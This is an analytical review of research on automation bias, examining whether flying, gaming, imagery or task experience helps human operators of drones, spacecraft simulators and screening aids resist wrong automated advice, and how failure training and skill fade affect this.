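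The aid never missed a weapon, so the experiment couldn't test omission errors. Agreeing with "No target" was always correct, which makes the screeners' 96% reliance look like good judgement. If the aid had sometimes missed a gun, the same habit might have led them to let the gun through. This matters because experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. Chavaillaz and colleagues recommend studying aids that miss weapons.

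### What a comparison needs to report

To show whether experience protects people, a study should report how often each group accepted right advice, how often it accepted wrong advice, and how accurate it was without the aid. The study should also report responses to alarms separately from responses to messages that nothing is wrong.

Many studies don't measure both over-reliance and under-reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance but only eight measured under-reliance. Ten did use a related measure, though, which was how often people gave up a wrong answer to follow correct advice.

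Studies should measure unaided accuracy on the same cases as aided accuracy, and report it separately for cases where the aid was right and where it was wrong, because people may also tend to get wrong the cases the aid gets wrong. Berger and colleagues looked at cases where the AI was wrong and one person had disagreed with it. A second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, still chose that same wrong answer 53% of the time. A study that used people's average accuracy over all cases as its baseline would count many such errors as automation bias, even though people would have made them without the aid.

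Asking participants for an answer before they see the advice gives this baseline for each case, but it may also make novices behave more like experts. Randomly assigning some people in each group to work without the aid avoids this problem but gives only group averages. A study with enough participants could use both methods and check whether asking for a first answer shrinks the gap between novices and experienced people.

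## Whether experience carries over from a related domain

The airport screeners used an aid for a task they already did at work. By contrast, a former pilot who starts supervising an unmanned aircraft may have thousands of flight hours but may never have watched drone video or used the labelling software. Anyone who hires her for her flying experience assumes that some of what she learned in the cockpit will help, an effect psychologists call transfer.

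### What theories of transfer predict

In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth reported experiments in which people practised estimating the areas of rectangles and then estimated areas of other sizes and shapes. The practice helped much less with the new shapes than with the old ones. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task improves another only to the extent that the two share elements.

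If they were right, flying does not give pilots a general ability to supervise machines. A pilot has learned to compare the heading she set with the aircraft's actual heading, and she can make the same comparison at a drone station. But flying probably didn't teach her what a military truck's cab looks like from above.

The theory is hard to test because it doesn't define "element". An element could be as broad as "check one source of information against another", which flying shares with nearly every supervisory job, or as narrow as "look at the altimeter in the top row of the panel", which a new display would remove.

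In 2002, Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci described transfer as near or far depending on how much the new situation differs from the old one. They listed ways in which it can differ, including the field of knowledge, the physical setting, the purpose of the task and the time since the person learned the skill. A pilot who moves to a drone station still works in aviation but is no longer in the aircraft, so her transfer is near in field of knowledge and far in physical setting.

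Barnett and Ceci also asked whether people have to realise for themselves that an old skill applies. A wrong label prompts the operator to use what she knows, but a missing alert doesn't, so related-domain experience should help more against commission errors than omission errors.

People with the same number of flight hours may also differ in how well their skills transfer. In 1986, Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts, who are fast and accurate while conditions stay the same, from adaptive experts, who understand why their methods work and can change them. A routine expert might scan the drone's instruments in the order she used in the cockpit and never look at the labels. An adaptive expert would ask what the software can't detect and focus her checks there. The distinction is plausible but hard to use in hiring, because flight hours don't show which kind of expert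 a pilot has become.

### What carries over and what is new

At a drone station, a former pilot is better prepared than an analyst of aerial video to notice a fault in the aircraft. She knows how wind pushes an aircraft off course, what a falling engine speed means and how much time a turn takes, and she has practised dividing her attention between instruments, radio and traffic. The analyst knows how shadows reveal a vehicle's height, how vehicles look in infrared and how often a first impression turns out to be wrong, and so is better prepared to notice a wrong label.

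Some of the pilot's habits won't work at a drone's ground station. In a cockpit she can hear a rough engine and feel a vibration, but at the station she may have only numbers on a screen. *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience* (Williams, 2012) describes a review of US military drone accidents that found problems with instruments and sensory feedback in 26.5% of those involving the Predator. Such problems were less apparent in accidents with other drones. The reviewers speculated that Air Force drone pilots, who had flown crewed aircraft, were more likely to notice that information was missing, but noticing this doesn't give a pilot the missing information.

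Above all, neither the pilot nor the analyst knows when this aid tends to be wrong. Suppose the software labels 100 vehicles and gets six wrong, and five of those six are civilian trucks with canvas covers. Only ten of the 100 vehicles have such covers. An operator who knows that the software often mislabels covered vehicles can replay the video for those ten and find five of the six errors, whereas replaying it for ten vehicles chosen at random would find an average of 0.6.

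A novice who had spent a morning studying the software's past mistakes might therefore choose what to check better than a pilot with 20 years of experience. The novice would still need to recognise a civilian truck in the replay. The analyst's experience would help with that, but the pilot's would not help with either step.

Experience in a related domain could affect how well people do the task, how much they say they trust the system, or how well they resist its wrong advice. Most studies of drone operators measure only task performance or stated trust. Neither is a good measure of resistance, since someone who flies an accurate route may still accept a wrong label from the system.

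### Pilots and non-pilots handling failures

Williams ran his experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which at the time required a crewed-aircraft pilot certificate for most drone operations. He compared 16 pilots with 16 people who had never flown an aircraft. The pilots had 73 to 3,000 flight hours, with a median of 265. None of the participants had operated a drone before.

Each participant supervised a simulated aircraft for about 40 minutes. Software flew the whole route for half of each group, while the other half entered each heading and altitude change with a mouse. Half of the participants had engine noise and an audible alarm, and the rest had only the display. Williams introduced four failures during the flight, each affecting either the heading control or the engine.

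When the heading control failed, the aircraft drifted off its commanded heading, and the display gave a warning once the difference reached 10 degrees. The correct response was to press a recovery button. Three of the eight pilots without sound pressed it before the warning appeared. None of the eight pilots with sound or the 16 non-pilots did.

This is the most direct evidence that flying experience helps people notice a problem before the automation reports it, but it is weak. Williams reports a p-value of 0.019 from a chi-squared test, which is unreliable with so few early responders. If three early responders were picked at random from the 32 participants, there would be about a 4.5% chance that they were all in the same one of the four groups, and about an 11% chance that they were all pilots.

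The pilots may not have been better at noticing the drift. Williams saw that some people in both groups noticed it early but held the cursor over the recovery button until the warning came. The three pilots may have stood out for their willingness to act before the warning, which would still be valuable in a job where the warning sometimes fails. But no pilot who had an audible alarm acted early, so even a simple alarm may lead experienced people to wait.

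The result was different for engine failures, where flying experience had no significant effect. A quarter of the participants without sound took more than five seconds to respond, while everyone with sound responded in time. The theory of shared elements could explain the difference, because comparing two headings is much the same task in a cockpit and at a drone station, whereas pilots usually hear or feel an engine failure. But the silent condition had only eight pilots and eight non-pilots, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from flying experience.

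Pilots and non-pilots differed most clearly in steering. The aircraft began about three degrees off the correct heading and would have missed its next waypoint by 0.8 miles. All of the pilots who were steering corrected the heading, but several non-pilots did not, even though a box on the screen showed how far the aircraft was from its route. Many non-pilots, but no pilots, also let the aircraft continue off course after recovering from a heading failure.

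This is better task performance, not resistance to wrong advice. Still, the habit behind it, comparing where the aircraft is with where it should be, could expose a silent failure. The same habit led one pilot to miss an approaching aircraft, after zooming the map in to a width of one mile to follow the route more closely. One non-pilot also missed traffic, although it was visible on the map. Overall, the groups were about equally good at reporting traffic, but nearly everyone did this well, so the task left little room for pilots to show an advantage.

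Williams found it hard to believe that only the pilots had noticed the aircraft going off course, and he doubted that training was the only explanation. People who become pilots may already tend to correct small errors. He also hadn't asked the pilots how much they had used automation in the cockpit. The groups differed in other ways too, with 12 men among the pilots and seven among the non-pilots.

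The early responses may be compatible with the 1998 finding that experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors than inexperienced ones, because that study compared pilots only with other pilots. People could learn to watch the heading when they learn to fly, then stop watching it after years of using reliable automation. This is only a possibility, since the two experiments also used different tasks.

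### When to leave the automation in control

Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues (2017), in *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators’ accuracy and confidence of decisions*, gave 60 people repeated choices between trusting the automation and taking over. There were 15 people in each of four groups: professional pilots, private pilots, video-game players, and a control group with neither flying nor gaming experience.

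Participants watched a 33-minute simulation of an unmanned cargo flight from Liverpool to Blackpool. The researchers paused it 21 times, and each time participants had 45 seconds to choose one of three actions. The choices always included leaving the automation in control and flying the aircraft manually. The researchers had decided in advance which action was best, and two experts on flying drones had confirmed each answer. Seven decisions involved low danger, seven medium and seven high. Participants also rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 10.

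| Group | Mean age | Correct decisions (of 21) | Correct high-danger decisions (of 7) | Average confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 39 | 13.5 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Video-game players | 22 | 14.8 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| Private pilots | 45 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 7.6 |
| Professional pilots | 46 | 15.7 | 4.7 | 8.6 |

The groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, and Wheatcroft and colleagues conclude that people without pilot training could do the job, given good information and training. That may be true, but the data are consistent with flying experience giving either no advantage or a large one. Professional pilots made 2.2 more correct decisions than the control group, with a rough 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 4.6.

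The evidence that experience raised confidence is stronger. Professional pilots and video-game players were both significantly more confident than the control group. Confidence is useful if it rises when people are right and falls when they are wrong, so Wheatcroft and colleagues calculated the correlation between each person's confidence and accuracy. The average correlation in the four groups ranged from 0.23 to 0.34, and the groups did not differ significantly. Experience seems to have made people surer of their decisions without making them better at telling which ones were wrong.

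Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest that video-game players were less overconfident, because when danger was high they had the highest correlation between confidence and accuracy of any group (0.27, against 0.04 for professional pilots). This conclusion is weakly supported, because the gap is about one and a half times its standard error and each person's correlation comes from only seven decisions.

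They also report some support for automation bias. Across all groups, confidence scores averaged 38.3 for decisions to leave the automation in control and 16.3 for decisions to intervene. However, these scores appear to be totals over different numbers of decisions, five for the first and two for the second. At each level of danger, the two scores add up almost exactly to the total for all seven decisions, and no group's score for intervening exceeds 20, the most that two ratings could produce.

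If that reading is right, average confidence per decision in low danger was 8.6 for manual decisions and 7.8 for automated ones. In high danger, it was 7.4 for manual decisions and 7.5 for automated ones. The participants would then have been no more confident in the automation than in themselves, and their confidence ratings would not be evidence of automation bias.

We could still learn a lot about over-reliance from the study if the researchers counted failures to intervene separately from needless interventions. The professional pilots' extra correct answers could have come from catching more of the automation's mistakes, interfering less when it was working well, or knowing aviation rules.

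### How far pilots trust drones

Pilots could also bring attitudes towards automation with them. Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation*, surveyed 38 operators of unmanned aircraft and compared those who had at least 100 hours of crewed flying with those who had fewer. The two groups did not differ in general propensity to trust automation, but the operators with more crewed experience rated unmanned aircraft systems as significantly less trustworthy.

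This combination suggests that experience flying crewed aircraft is associated with doubts about drones in particular. Pilots may compare a drone with the aircraft they used to fly and find that it gives them less information. People with more crewed experience may also operate different drones, perhaps larger or more demanding ones, and rate those accurately. With 38 respondents, the survey could also have missed a small difference in general trust.

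Lower ratings don't show that these operators catch more errors. Pilots may even doubt a system and still use it heavily. Wheatcroft and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Riley's group in which pilots relied on automation more than students did. In the baggage-screening experiment, Chavaillaz and colleagues found no link between how much the professional screeners said they trusted the aid and how often they agreed with it. Among the students, trust ratings were linked to agreement only when the aid raised an alarm. If experienced people's ratings predict their behaviour that poorly, a drone unit can't use a survey to identify which operators will override a wrong label.

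*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes a US Air Force experiment that tested for a "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable machine reduces people's trust in the reliable machines around it. Earlier tests of the effect had all taken place in laboratories. Joseph Lyons and his colleagues used a realistic cockpit simulator and 13 active or retired fighter pilots, who had flown aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35.

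Each pilot flew six scenarios while supervising four drones. In four of them, one drone made errors, and in the other two all the drones worked perfectly. The pilots had to watch for errors, report anything unusual and choose one drone to strike a target on the ground. The unreliable drone did not significantly reduce their trust in the others, but it increased their workload.

Trusting each drone according to its own record is sensible because it lets a pilot spend her time checking the one that needs it. Marchand and colleagues found a similar pattern: operational aircrew followed the more reliable source more often than student pilots did. But Lyons's experiment had no novice group, so it can't show that flying experience produced this pattern. The realistic simulator or more noticeable errors could also explain why the results differed from those of earlier studies. With 13 pilots, the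 experiment could have missed a moderate pull-down effect, and Lyons called for replication.

To distrust only the unreliable drone, a pilot must first notice its errors. The main finding is about trust in the other drones, not how many errors the pilots missed. If a drone's mistakes were too subtle to notice, its record would look as good as the others', and a pilot using the same strategy would trust it.

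### Video-game players

Lin (2017) cites the US Air Force's increased need for drone operators as a reason to recruit from new groups. Video-game players are an obvious candidate because they are used to tracking several things on a screen and acting through a controller, and they don't expect to feel an engine's vibration. Gaming has less in common with military aviation than flying does, but its physical setting is more like that of a drone station.

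Some of gamers' and pilots' skills seem to carry over to operating drones. McKinley and McIntire found in 2009 that both groups controlled and landed a simulated drone better than people with neither kind of experience, and did not differ significantly from each other. On other tests by McKinley's group, pilots were better at handling several tasks at once, and gamers were better at finding, identifying and tracking targets visually. This fits the theory of shared elements quite well, since each group did better on the skills it had practised.

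In a simulation where 101 people each supervised several unmanned aircraft for an hour, those with more gaming expertise trusted the automation more when conditions were demanding. They also did better on a demanding part of the surveillance task and reported less distress and worry. The trade-off between trust and self-confidence might lead us to expect them to trust the automation less, because people who are good at a task should need less help.

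This has at least two explanations. Gamers may have learned from games that handing routine work to the computer frees them for harder work, in which case their trust helped them do well. Or they may have been comfortable enough with the software to stop checking it. The difference matters a great deal for automation bias, but the trust measure alone can't show which explanation is right. If the aid was usually right, trusting it more under pressure may have been the best policy, even for someone who sometimes made errors by following it.

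*Automation Reliability And Other Contextual Factors In Multi-Uav Operator Selection* supports the more favourable explanation. In the study, tired participants supervised several drones with an automated aid of either high or low reliability. Those with more gaming expertise relied less on the low-reliability aid and were also less stressed. Gamers may therefore be willing to use automation but quicker to stop relying on it when it performs badly.

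Good calibration to an aid's error rate doesn't necessarily mean good discrimination between its correct and incorrect labels. Suppose one aid is wrong 5% of the time and another 40% of the time. An operator who can't tell which labels are wrong should still follow the second aid less often, because any given label from it is more likely to be wrong.

People choose to play video games, just as they choose to become pilots. Those with fast reactions and good spatial skills may enjoy games more and play them more often. An air force could then use gaming expertise to identify good recruits even if gaming had not improved their skills. Whether gaming improves skills may not matter to an air force that only wants to select operators, but it should matter to one that plans to train them with games.

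### Experience with images and video

The most relevant experiment for the drone example would have aerial-video analysts, pilots and novices use the same target-recognition software, with some of its labels wrong. Very few such experiments have been published. Researchers have tested experienced operators without a novice group, and have compared novices with people who have flying experience, but they have rarely compared people with different amounts of practice at reading aerial images.

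*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) has some of the features needed to test this. The researchers showed videos of drone missions to online workers with no drone expertise and to seven people with experience of flying autonomous aircraft. Each drone explained its own behaviour, sometimes incorrectly. They paused the video after an explanation and asked participants what they thought was happening. Participants could compare the drone's report with its video stream and its position on a map, so the task tests whether people check an automated claim against other evidence.

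The design suits the question, but a group of seven is far too small to answer it. If three of the seven accepted a wrong explanation, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate among such people would run from about 10% to 82%. The seven also included certified pilots, hobbyists and drone researchers. A researcher who builds these systems may know how they fail, while a pilot may know only how aircraft fly, so an average over the group would mix different kinds of experience.

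An Army study with a realistic target-recognition aid and experienced users has the opposite problem. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021) recruited 22 qualified operators of the Gray Eagle and Shadow drones, who averaged about six years' experience and 878 flight hours. Each operator spent an hour controlling a simulated drone's camera and searching for an important target in a busy civilian area. Meanwhile, the aid reported the locations of supposed enemy armoured vehicles, and the operator had to confirm or deny each report.

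The aid gave accurate reports 90% of the time for half of the operators and 70% of the time for the other half. These operators had the kind of experience that should help them notice the difference, and to some extent they did. Those with the more accurate aid rated it higher for analysing problems consistently and agreed more strongly that they would believe the system over themselves when uncertain. But the groups' scores on two standard trust questionnaires did not differ significantly.

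Wilson and colleagues expected a difference of about one standard deviation and found one of less than 0.2. With 11 people in each group, the standard error is about 0.43 standard deviations, so the true difference could still be substantial, and the operators may have been sensitive to the aid's errors. The operators were also tired, since most started the session in the evening after a working day of more than 12 hours. In a further analysis, the difference in trust between the two aids was largest among the most tired operators, but dividing 22 people into three levels of tiredness leaves very few in each.

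The researchers recorded how operators used the aid, but their published comparisons are of trust ratings. The number of times operators confirmed a vehicle that wasn't there would be a much better measure of automation bias. Adding a group of novices and a group of pilots who had never operated a drone's camera would then show whether flying experience helps with this task or only experience with the imagery does. The Army already has the simulator and the aid, so the main difficulty would be finding enough qualified people.

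The West Point experiment measured resistance to wrong advice about images, but its cadets did not have years of experience flying or interpreting video. Their advantage over the public is therefore weak evidence about whether a pilot's knowledge of aircraft carries over to judging labels on trucks.

Evidence from other fields gives some reason to doubt that experience carries over from a related domain. The two studies in the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that gave domain experts a task from outside their own work both found automation bias. If a general habit of careful judgement protected experts, it should have protected them on these tasks too.

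Two studies are weak evidence that experience fails to carry over from a related domain, and the survey counts medical students among its domain experts. Students on an unfamiliar task lack both long experience and relevant practice, so their errors don't show that long experience fails to transfer. A fairer test would compare senior and junior radiologists using an aid, both on a type of scan the senior radiologists seldom read and on the types they read every day.

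## Whether experience of the task or of automation matters more

A video analyst with ten years in the job has usually spent many of them working with labelling software. Practice with video helps her recognise a wrong label, but she may also have learned from using the software that looking for wrong labels is a waste of effort. A study that records only years of service cannot separate these two effects, which can cancel each other out.

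To catch a wrong label, an operator has to check it and then recognise the error. Suppose the analyst recognises 90% of the errors she checks but checks only 40% of labels, chosen at random. She catches 36% of the errors. A novice recognises only half of the errors he checks, but he checks 80% of labels, so he catches 40%. If the analyst checked as often as he does, she would catch 72%.

### What trouble-free use teaches

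People rarely see reliable automation fail. If an aid fails once in 1,000 uses, an operator has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure in 100 uses (0.999¹⁰⁰) and about a 37% chance of seeing none in 1,000. These figures assume that the operator notices every failure. Checking less often makes the aid appear more reliable. If the operator checks only one output in ten, the chance of seeing no failure in 100 uses rises to 99%.

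A clean record is also weaker evidence of reliability than it may seem. An aid that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of working 100 times in a row, so 100 successful uses don't show that the failure rate is close to one in 1,000.

*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes how failing to check an automated aid could become a habit. Correct advice builds trust, and people who trust an aid put less effort into checking it. Usually nothing goes wrong, which encourages them to check even less. Seeing the aid fail encourages them to check more.

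People may also check less because they have learned that checking isn't worth it. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, had 41 university students operate a simulated surveillance drone for 100 ten-second trials. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred while looking for people in four photographs. They could see only one task at a time, and switching took half a second. An aid reported "danger" or "safe", and was right in 80 trials.

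Schuler and Yang measured how often students followed the aid without looking at the photographs.

| | First 25 trials | Last 25 trials |
|---|---|---|
| "Danger" reports followed without checking | 29% | 54% |
| "Safe" reports followed without checking | 44% | 65% |
| Tracking score (maximum 250) | 156 | 202 |
| Detection score (maximum 125) | 102 | 99 |

Total scores rose significantly, and all of the gain came from tracking. Some of it was probably ordinary practice with the joystick, since the share of time students spent on the tracking display rose only slightly, from 89% at the start to 94% at the end. The study had no group without the aid, so we can't tell how much the students would have improved anyway.

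Depending more on a good aid is not by itself automation bias, and these students had good reason to check less. By a rough calculation from the scoring rules, someone who followed every recommendation and reported each threat within a second would have scored about 97 for detection in 25 trials. Someone who checked every photograph perfectly but took three seconds to report each threat would have scored about 113. Checking perfectly therefore added about 0.6 points per trial, while tracking was worth up to ten. Students who lost more than 0.6 tracking points per trial by looking away to check were better off following the aid.

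The aid missed 11 of the 32 threats, and students lost at most five points for each threat they missed. These errors would have very different consequences in a real surveillance mission, so the same habit could be sensible in the laboratory but complacent at work.

Students with the same amount of practice also ended up with opposite habits, which the averages don't show. By the last 25 trials, 16 students followed more than 90% of "danger" reports without checking, up from four at the start. Another 15 did so for less than 10%. Schuler and Yang call the second pattern "extreme disuse", but it includes students who looked at the photographs and then agreed with the aid.

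The students' use of the aid wasn't trouble-free. It failed in a fifth of the trials, and feedback after each trial let them learn how often it was wrong even when they didn't check. The experiment also can't separate the two kinds of experience, because every trial gave students more practice with both the task and the aid.

### Training people with failures

Experience with automation can include seeing it fail as well as using it without trouble. Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin has used a simulated spacecraft life-support system to test whether seeing failures makes people more careful. When a part such as a valve breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm and offers a diagnosis. Operators can check the diagnosis by clicking to reveal tank levels, gas flows and graphs, but they also have two smaller tasks to do at the same time.

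In a 2008 experiment with 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some people to rare failures of the aid during training. Those people later checked its diagnoses significantly more thoroughly, though some checks were still incomplete. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the 2008 participants followed a wrong diagnosis. That figure combines people who saw failures in training with people who didn't, so it doesn't show how many errors the exposure prevented.

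The benefit of experience with automation may depend on which failures people see. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes an earlier report in which an aid gave participants wrong diagnoses during training. They checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but when the aid was silent, they didn't look at the system more often for faults it might have missed.

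Bahner and colleagues then tried the reverse. They told 24 engineering students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults in training. One student didn't follow the instructions, so the results cover the other 23.

In the test that followed, students who had experienced missed alarms requested information about 19 times a minute while the aid was silent, compared with 14 for the others. The first time the aid missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18% of those with failure training. The training had no detectable effect on commission errors, and 74% of all the students followed a wrong diagnosis at the end.

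These results help explain why warnings and general practice often help less than expected. A warning that the aid might fail left most students unprepared for a missed alarm, but they seem to have learned a good deal from experiencing just one in the test. When the aid missed another fault, only 22% of the warned group missed it too, close to the 18% in the trained group. Operators can learn this safely in a simulator, but learning it at work could have serious consequences.

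Experience of missed alarms reduced only omission errors, while the instruction that Skitka and colleagues tested reduced only commission errors. Operators who need protection from both should probably practise with automation that misses events and automation that gives wrong advice.

Reichenbach and colleagues compared the effect of seeing a failure with that of trouble-free use. They trained 88 engineering students for several hours to diagnose faults by hand, and the students had to pass a test before entering the experiment. The students then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one. Half of each group had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start.

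| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing the automation fail earlier reduced commission errors from 20% to 5%. This is fairly good evidence that seeing a failure protects people, though it rests on only 11 errors. During the longer sessions, students who had seen a failure viewed 97% of the information needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and did not take significantly longer.

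The experiment doesn't support the idea that trouble-free use makes people careless. Trust rose as correct diagnoses accumulated, but checking didn't fall significantly, and students made no more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. However, 20 diagnoses in two hours are a poor substitute for ten years at work. The students also knew that the aid was imperfect, and the groups were too small to rule out a moderate increase in errors.

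It is also unclear how long operators keep checking carefully after a failure. Trust recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses while checking stayed high. But *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (Wood, 2004), a preliminary review for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, describes research in which people were poor at detecting an automated system's failures when its reliability was constant, even after a catastrophic failure. They monitored well when its reliability varied. Operators may therefore need to see failures from time to time, not just once during training.

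One research group ran all the failure-training experiments described here, and its participants were mostly engineering students using versions of the same simulator. It is uncertain whether professionals would respond similarly. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan does not show whether they would, because it had no untrained group.

### Knowing the task but following the aid

Manzey and colleagues also tested whether people would use their knowledge of the task when an aid was available. They trained 56 engineering students to diagnose the simulator's faults by hand. One group of 14 continued without help, while three groups of 14 used different versions of the aid. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

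Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without one diagnosed the same fault correctly. The researchers assigned the groups at random after the same training, so a difference in task knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap. Most of the students who followed the aid could probably have diagnosed the fault correctly without it.

The aid was still useful overall. Students with the aid correctly diagnosed nearly all of the other 18 faults, compared with about 91% for those without it. If everyone who rejected the wrong diagnosis went on to find the right one, students with the aid got about 18.6 of the 19 faults right on average, compared with 17.3 for those without it.

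More checking would not have prevented all the errors. Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the information they needed to reject it, but they spent less time on each reading than those who caught the error. Reichenbach and colleagues questioned students immediately after the wrong diagnosis and found something similar. Of the 11 in their study who had followed it, six hadn't opened all the necessary information. Four had opened it but couldn't correctly recall what it showed, including three who remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the flow was much too low, and only one knew that the evidence contradicted the aid.

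Experienced professionals can make this kind of mistake too. Wood describes a study in which 19 of 20 experienced crews shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although nothing else suggested a fire. The pilots believed they had seen information that confirmed the warning, so their own accounts would have suggested that they had checked properly.

An expert who recognises 90% of the errors she looks at may therefore recognise far fewer when she expects the aid to be right. Trouble-free use of the aid could reduce both how often she checks its output and how much she notices when she does.

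Task experience can even make a wrong output look right. Wood describes an Airbus A340-600 crew who prepared for take-off with a weight of 240 tonnes entered instead of 340. The resulting take-off figures looked familiar because they were reasonable for the smaller A340-300, which these pilots were also qualified to fly. The crew missed the error despite careful cross-checks, but a relief pilot caught it. A novice might also have missed the error, but through not knowing what any of the figures should be.

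### Whether knowledge of AI can replace knowledge of the task

People can also learn about automation's failures by reading or by using other systems. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, using the aircraft-identification task later given to the West Point cadets. They scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, with 40% of the score for familiarity, 40% for experience such as programming or using AI applications, and 20% for two knowledge questions.

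In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, people with the least AI background changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. On this account, beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot are better at judging when to use it.

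The evidence for the fall is weaker than these figures suggest. The published coefficients put the peak at a score of about 0.42, but the average respondent scored 0.23, so most people were on the rising part of the curve. The coefficients seem to give 16% only at a score of 1, and nobody scored above about 0.9. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary statistics, they give about 19%. Unadjusted average switching rates also fell among people with more background, but high scores were rare, and only 25 people got full marks on both knowledge questions.

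The rates also combine switches to right and wrong answers, so a fall could mean better judgement or only more caution. A supplementary analysis separates the two kinds of switch for people who had done badly in the practice rounds. About half of the switches made by those with little AI background were from a wrong answer to a right one, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most.

This is better evidence that knowledge of AI improves judgement, because someone whose first answers were no better than guesses and who switched at random would be right about half the time. The evidence is still limited because few people had high scores. People who learn about AI may also pay more attention to surveys, and looking carefully at the aircraft a second time would improve their answers whatever they knew about AI.

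The survey can't show whether knowledge of AI replaces knowledge of the task, because few respondents knew the task well. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5. Those with perfect practice scores switched answers less often after AI advice (18%, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right), but this rate combines right and wrong advice.

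Knowledge of AI can probably replace only part of what an experienced operator knows. The drone operator could learn from it that image software makes mistakes and that unusual lighting is a reason to check, but not what a civilian cab looks like. Even if it led the novice to check every label, he would recognise only half of the errors.

### When automation weakens task skill

Task experience can fade when automation does the work. In his 2004 review for the Civil Aviation Authority, Wood found much evidence that crews were becoming dependent on automation, but little research on whether they were losing their manual flying skills. Most of what he found on skill loss came from interviews and questionnaires. He also examined incident reports, but had not finished classifying them.

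*Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual instrument approach, in which they had to follow radio signals to the runway. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent flying practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience, experience on the aircraft type or time since flight school. A pilot with thousands of hours may therefore be worse at flying by hand than a colleague with fewer hours but more recent practice.

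The results don't show that automation alone caused the difference. Long-haul crews use automation heavily, but they also make only a few flights a month, so they would get little practice at landing even without an autopilot. The pilots also weren't randomly assigned to long-haul or short-haul work.

Flying accurately by hand and noticing that automation is wrong are different skills. A long-haul pilot may follow the radio signals unsteadily but see at once that the autopilot is descending too early. Being out of practice at manual flying could still weaken her protection against automation bias by making her less willing to disconnect the autopilot. The Civil Aviation Authority raised this concern when it commissioned Wood's review, as a risk to investigate rather than a finding.

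Taking over from an autopilot is also harder than routine flying. Bainbridge (1983) argues that an operator who has to take control may need more skill than average, because something has probably gone wrong already. A pilot who knows that her skills have faded might reasonably leave an autopilot she doubts in control.

But taking over can also be a mistake. Wood describes crews who disconnected the autopilot after their aircraft went too fast in turbulence, then strayed from their assigned altitude. He thought they could probably have avoided flying manually if they had understood the automation better. In these cases, knowing what the automation could do would have been more useful than being ready to override it.

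Operators may also lose the judgement they need to check the automation's output. Wood reports a concern that pilots would get used to copying figures from one computer to another without asking whether they were reasonable. A printed performance table shows pilots how the right answer changes with weight, while a computer gives only a single answer. The decline in clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI is closer to this problem than the pilots' loss of manual accuracy, because clinicians need to be able to detect tumours themselves to catch the AI's mistakes.

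Skills don't always fade, however. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) found no general decline in performance when people returned to a complex control task for a second session, though they had expected one. But when faults were complex, people concentrated more on the main task, perhaps because they had less attention to spare for anything else.

None of these studies tests whether people whose skills have faded accept more wrong automated output as a result. The spacecraft experiment by Manzey and colleagues comes closest, because its participants returned to working by hand after two hours with the aid. They diagnosed faults faster than they had before using it, and about as accurately. Yet 18 of the 42 had just followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid, so in this experiment people failed to use their skill effectively while they still had it.

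Two hours is too short to show what happens over years, but the group with the most automated aid got slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level within limits when they returned to manual control, while the other aided groups improved. The most automated aid had made the repairs and adjustments for its users, so they missed the practice the others got.

A longer experiment would need to separate fading skill from growing trust, since both could make people accept more wrong advice. Researchers could ask trained operators to use a reliable aid for several months and randomly assign half of them to practice regularly without it. They could also randomly assign half of each group to see the aid fail occasionally, using planted failures. At the end, everyone would work without the aid and then with it, including some cases where it was wrong.

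If unaided practice reduced errors and planted failures did not, fading skill would be the more likely problem. If only the planted failures helped, operators would probably still have the skill but have stopped using it, and an organisation could keep its experts' protection without making them do more of the work by hand.
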